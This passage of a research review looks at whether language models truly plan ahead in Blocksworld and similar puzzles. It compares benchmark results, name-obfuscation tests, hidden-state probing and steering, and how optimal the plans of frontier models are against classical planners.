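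The first ability, mostly knowing which moves are legal and what they do, improved with model size and written reasoning. The second, knowing what can be reached at all and what every plan must pass through, barely improved. With written reasoning, Qwen3.5-27B predicted the effects of moves correctly 76 per cent of the time but answered only 57 per cent of one set of reachability questions correctly. That rose to 70 per cent when Huang and colleagues supplied a complete list of what could be reached. For these models, following the consequences of many moves seems harder than knowing what one move does.

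Hidden states also contained information that the models' answers did not reflect. Probes classified proposed answers as valid or invalid with an average accuracy of 0.66, compared with 0.50 for the models' own judgements. For questions about the effects of moves, the probes reached 0.88.

### From PlanBench to current reasoning models

*PlanBench* began in 2022 as a way to separate planning from recall. On 600 Blocksworld problems, GPT-4 found a valid plan for 34.3 per cent and the older InstructGPT-3 for 6.8 per cent. GPT-4 did no better at predicting the state that a given series of moves would produce, with 31.8 per cent correct. Predicting the state should be easier than planning for a model that plans by simulating moves, but the comparison is rough because a prediction had to match every detail of the state to count as correct.

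The benchmark also includes versions that replace the usual names with misleading words or random strings. The puzzle stays the same, so a conventional planning program is unaffected. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) found that o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering, did far better than earlier models but fell well short of solving the whole benchmark. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) described the earlier models as approximate retrievers and o1 as an approximate reasoner.

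Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, gradually replaced the names of the relations in Blocksworld, and a language model's rate of valid plans fell from 67.5 to 40 per cent. The model always attempted a plan but made more illegal and malformed moves, so it must have relied partly on what the original names usually mean.

*Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues, 2026) tested QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, on Blocksworld puzzles with normal and changed names. The model solved 96 per cent of 300 four-block puzzles with normal names, and 35 per cent when the names were changed so that, for example, "attack" meant "pick up". As the model reasoned, its hidden states for "attack" grew more similar to those for the same action under other invented names. The similarity levelled off after about 7,000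 tokens.

The researchers then averaged these later representations over all the namings and added them to the hidden states early in the reasoning on new puzzles. Accuracy rose, by up to 10 percentage points for some namings. Adding random vectors to early layers also helped, perhaps by weakening the misleading meanings, but from layer 20 on the averaged representations helped more. This is causal evidence that the model uses an internal representation of what an action does, but it does not show that the model simulates actions it has not yet written about.

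Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) report the most recent results on large Blocksworld problems in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, which they have since updated with newer models. They use 45 problems with up to 477 blocks and accept any valid plan, however long. They gave the planning program Scorpion Maidu 30 minutes for each problem.

| Planner | Solved, normal names | Solved, random names |
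|---|---|---|
| Scorpion Maidu | 29 | 29 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 19 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 21 | 12 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35 | 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34 | 31 |

The Gemini models plan well, but their success need not involve lookahead. According to Corrêa and colleagues, the models' reasoning often follows the simple strategy of putting every block on the table and then building the goal from there. Gemini 3.1 Pro also consistently recognised Blocksworld even when the names were randomised, so it could apply the same strategy there.

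Unsolvable puzzles are harder to handle with such a rule, because a planner has to establish that no sequence of moves would work. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) tested four models on 50 problems from five domains, ten of them unsolvable. The models, which were not the strongest available, recognised fewer than 10 per cent of the unsolvable cases. The best set-up solved 78 per cent of the solvable problems when it wrote the whole plan at once, but at most 40 per cent when it had to act step by step and an illegal move ended the attempt. The models seldom checked the current state before acting, and illegal moves ended most of the failed attempts.

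### Optimal plans that require no search

A shortest plan would be better evidence of lookahead if finding it required comparing alternatives. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, a Google DeepMind study from April 2026, tested whether Gemini 3 Pro could find shortest plans in Blocksworld and in an equivalent graph puzzle. In the graph, a central node represents the table, and each tower is an arm extending from it. A separate node represents the hand, and the model may detach only the last node of an arm. The puzzle has the same moves as Blocksworld, but nothing in its wording suggests blocks or gravity.

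In most of the problems, no tower contains more than one block that the goal mentions. The researchers could then calculate the length of the shortest plan directly:

steps = 2 × (blocks on top of goal blocks) + 2 × (goal blocks − 1)

In one problem with 50 blocks, b3 must go onto b16. Seven blocks sit on b3 and three on b16, so the shortest plan has 2 × 10 + 2 × 1 = 22 steps. Following the rule of clearing both blocks and then stacking b3 on b16 produces this plan immediately.

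The table gives the number of problems solved, using the detailed results in the appendix:

| How the problems grow | Problems | Blocksworld, valid plan | Blocksworld, shortest plan | Graph, valid plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher towers, one goal block | 48 | 13 | 13 | 14 |
| More towers, one goal block in each | 43 | 14 | 9 | 13 |
| Towers, height and goal blocks together | 33 | 16 | 16 | 14 |
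| More towers, two goal blocks in each | 50 | 18 | 5 | – |

The main text gives a success rate of about 58 per cent for the second and fourth sets, but these counts come to 33 and 36 per cent.

Some of the solved problems had shortest plans of 619 steps in Blocksworld and 1,284 in the graph version. The planning program LAMA failed on much smaller problems, but it had only 60 seconds for each. With 30 minutes in Corrêa and colleagues' test, it solved 28 of the 45 Blocksworld problems.

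These long plans are stronger evidence that the model tracks states accurately than that it looks ahead. When each tower held two goal blocks, the model could no longer treat the towers independently, and only 5 of its 18 valid plans were as short as possible. The researchers conclude that it fell back on a less efficient way of clearing the towers. One would expect this result if the model follows a rule that is optimal for some problems and cannot reliably find shorter plans for the rest.

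Its mistakes on the graph puzzle suggest the same conclusion. In the set where everything grew together, it failed 19 of the 33 problems, and in 12 of these its invalid plan had the optimal number of steps. In those cases, it had probably followed the right procedure but made a slip.

### Written search or learned geometry

The study proposes two explanations for Gemini's success. The first is that the model carries out an algorithm in its written reasoning. It finds a goal block, traces the blocks above it one by one, lists the moves that clear them and then goes on to the next goal block. The second is that the model internally represents blocks in the same tower as close together. It could then go straight to the right tower without tracing it, as small models do on star graphs they have memorised.

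The researchers favour the first explanation, mainly because successful plans took about 47 reasoning tokens per step, whatever their length. At that rate, a 600-step plan would need roughly 28,000 tokens. The summaries of the model's reasoning also list the blocks to be cleared in order.

A fixed procedure would use a constant number of tokens per step, but so would drafting a plan and checking it line by line. A search that tried different plans and abandoned some would probably need more tokens per step as problems got harder. The steady rate is therefore better evidence of working through a procedure than of searching among alternatives.

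The case for geometry is weaker. It starts from the question of how the model finds the right block in a shuffled list without reading all of it, but an attention head can find the block above b3 in one step, wherever the list mentions it. In addition, the evidence for geometric memory comes from graphs that models learned during training, whereas Gemini received each arrangement in the prompt. The researchers acknowledge this difference and leave open whether geometry helps, since they had no access to the model's hidden states.

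### What the written steps leave open

Google's interface shows only summaries of the reasoning. In the 50-block example, according to one summary, the model will start tracing the tower above b3, and the next summary lists all seven blocks. The model may have written out each lookup in between or made several in a single forward pass.

If a model writes out its intermediate steps, each forward pass only has to find one more block or copy one more line of a draft. A model can therefore produce a correct plan with hundreds of steps while looking only one or two steps ahead. Long written reasoning doesn't show that the planning horizon is short either, because a model may write down steps that it could have worked out silently.

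A direct test would ask for only the first move on new puzzles with deadlocks, without written reasoning. Varying how many moves pass before a wrong first move forces extra moves would help estimate how far ahead the model looks. The hidden states would have to be recorded before the model starts writing, because Kharlapenko and colleagues found that its representation of the puzzle changes as it writes.
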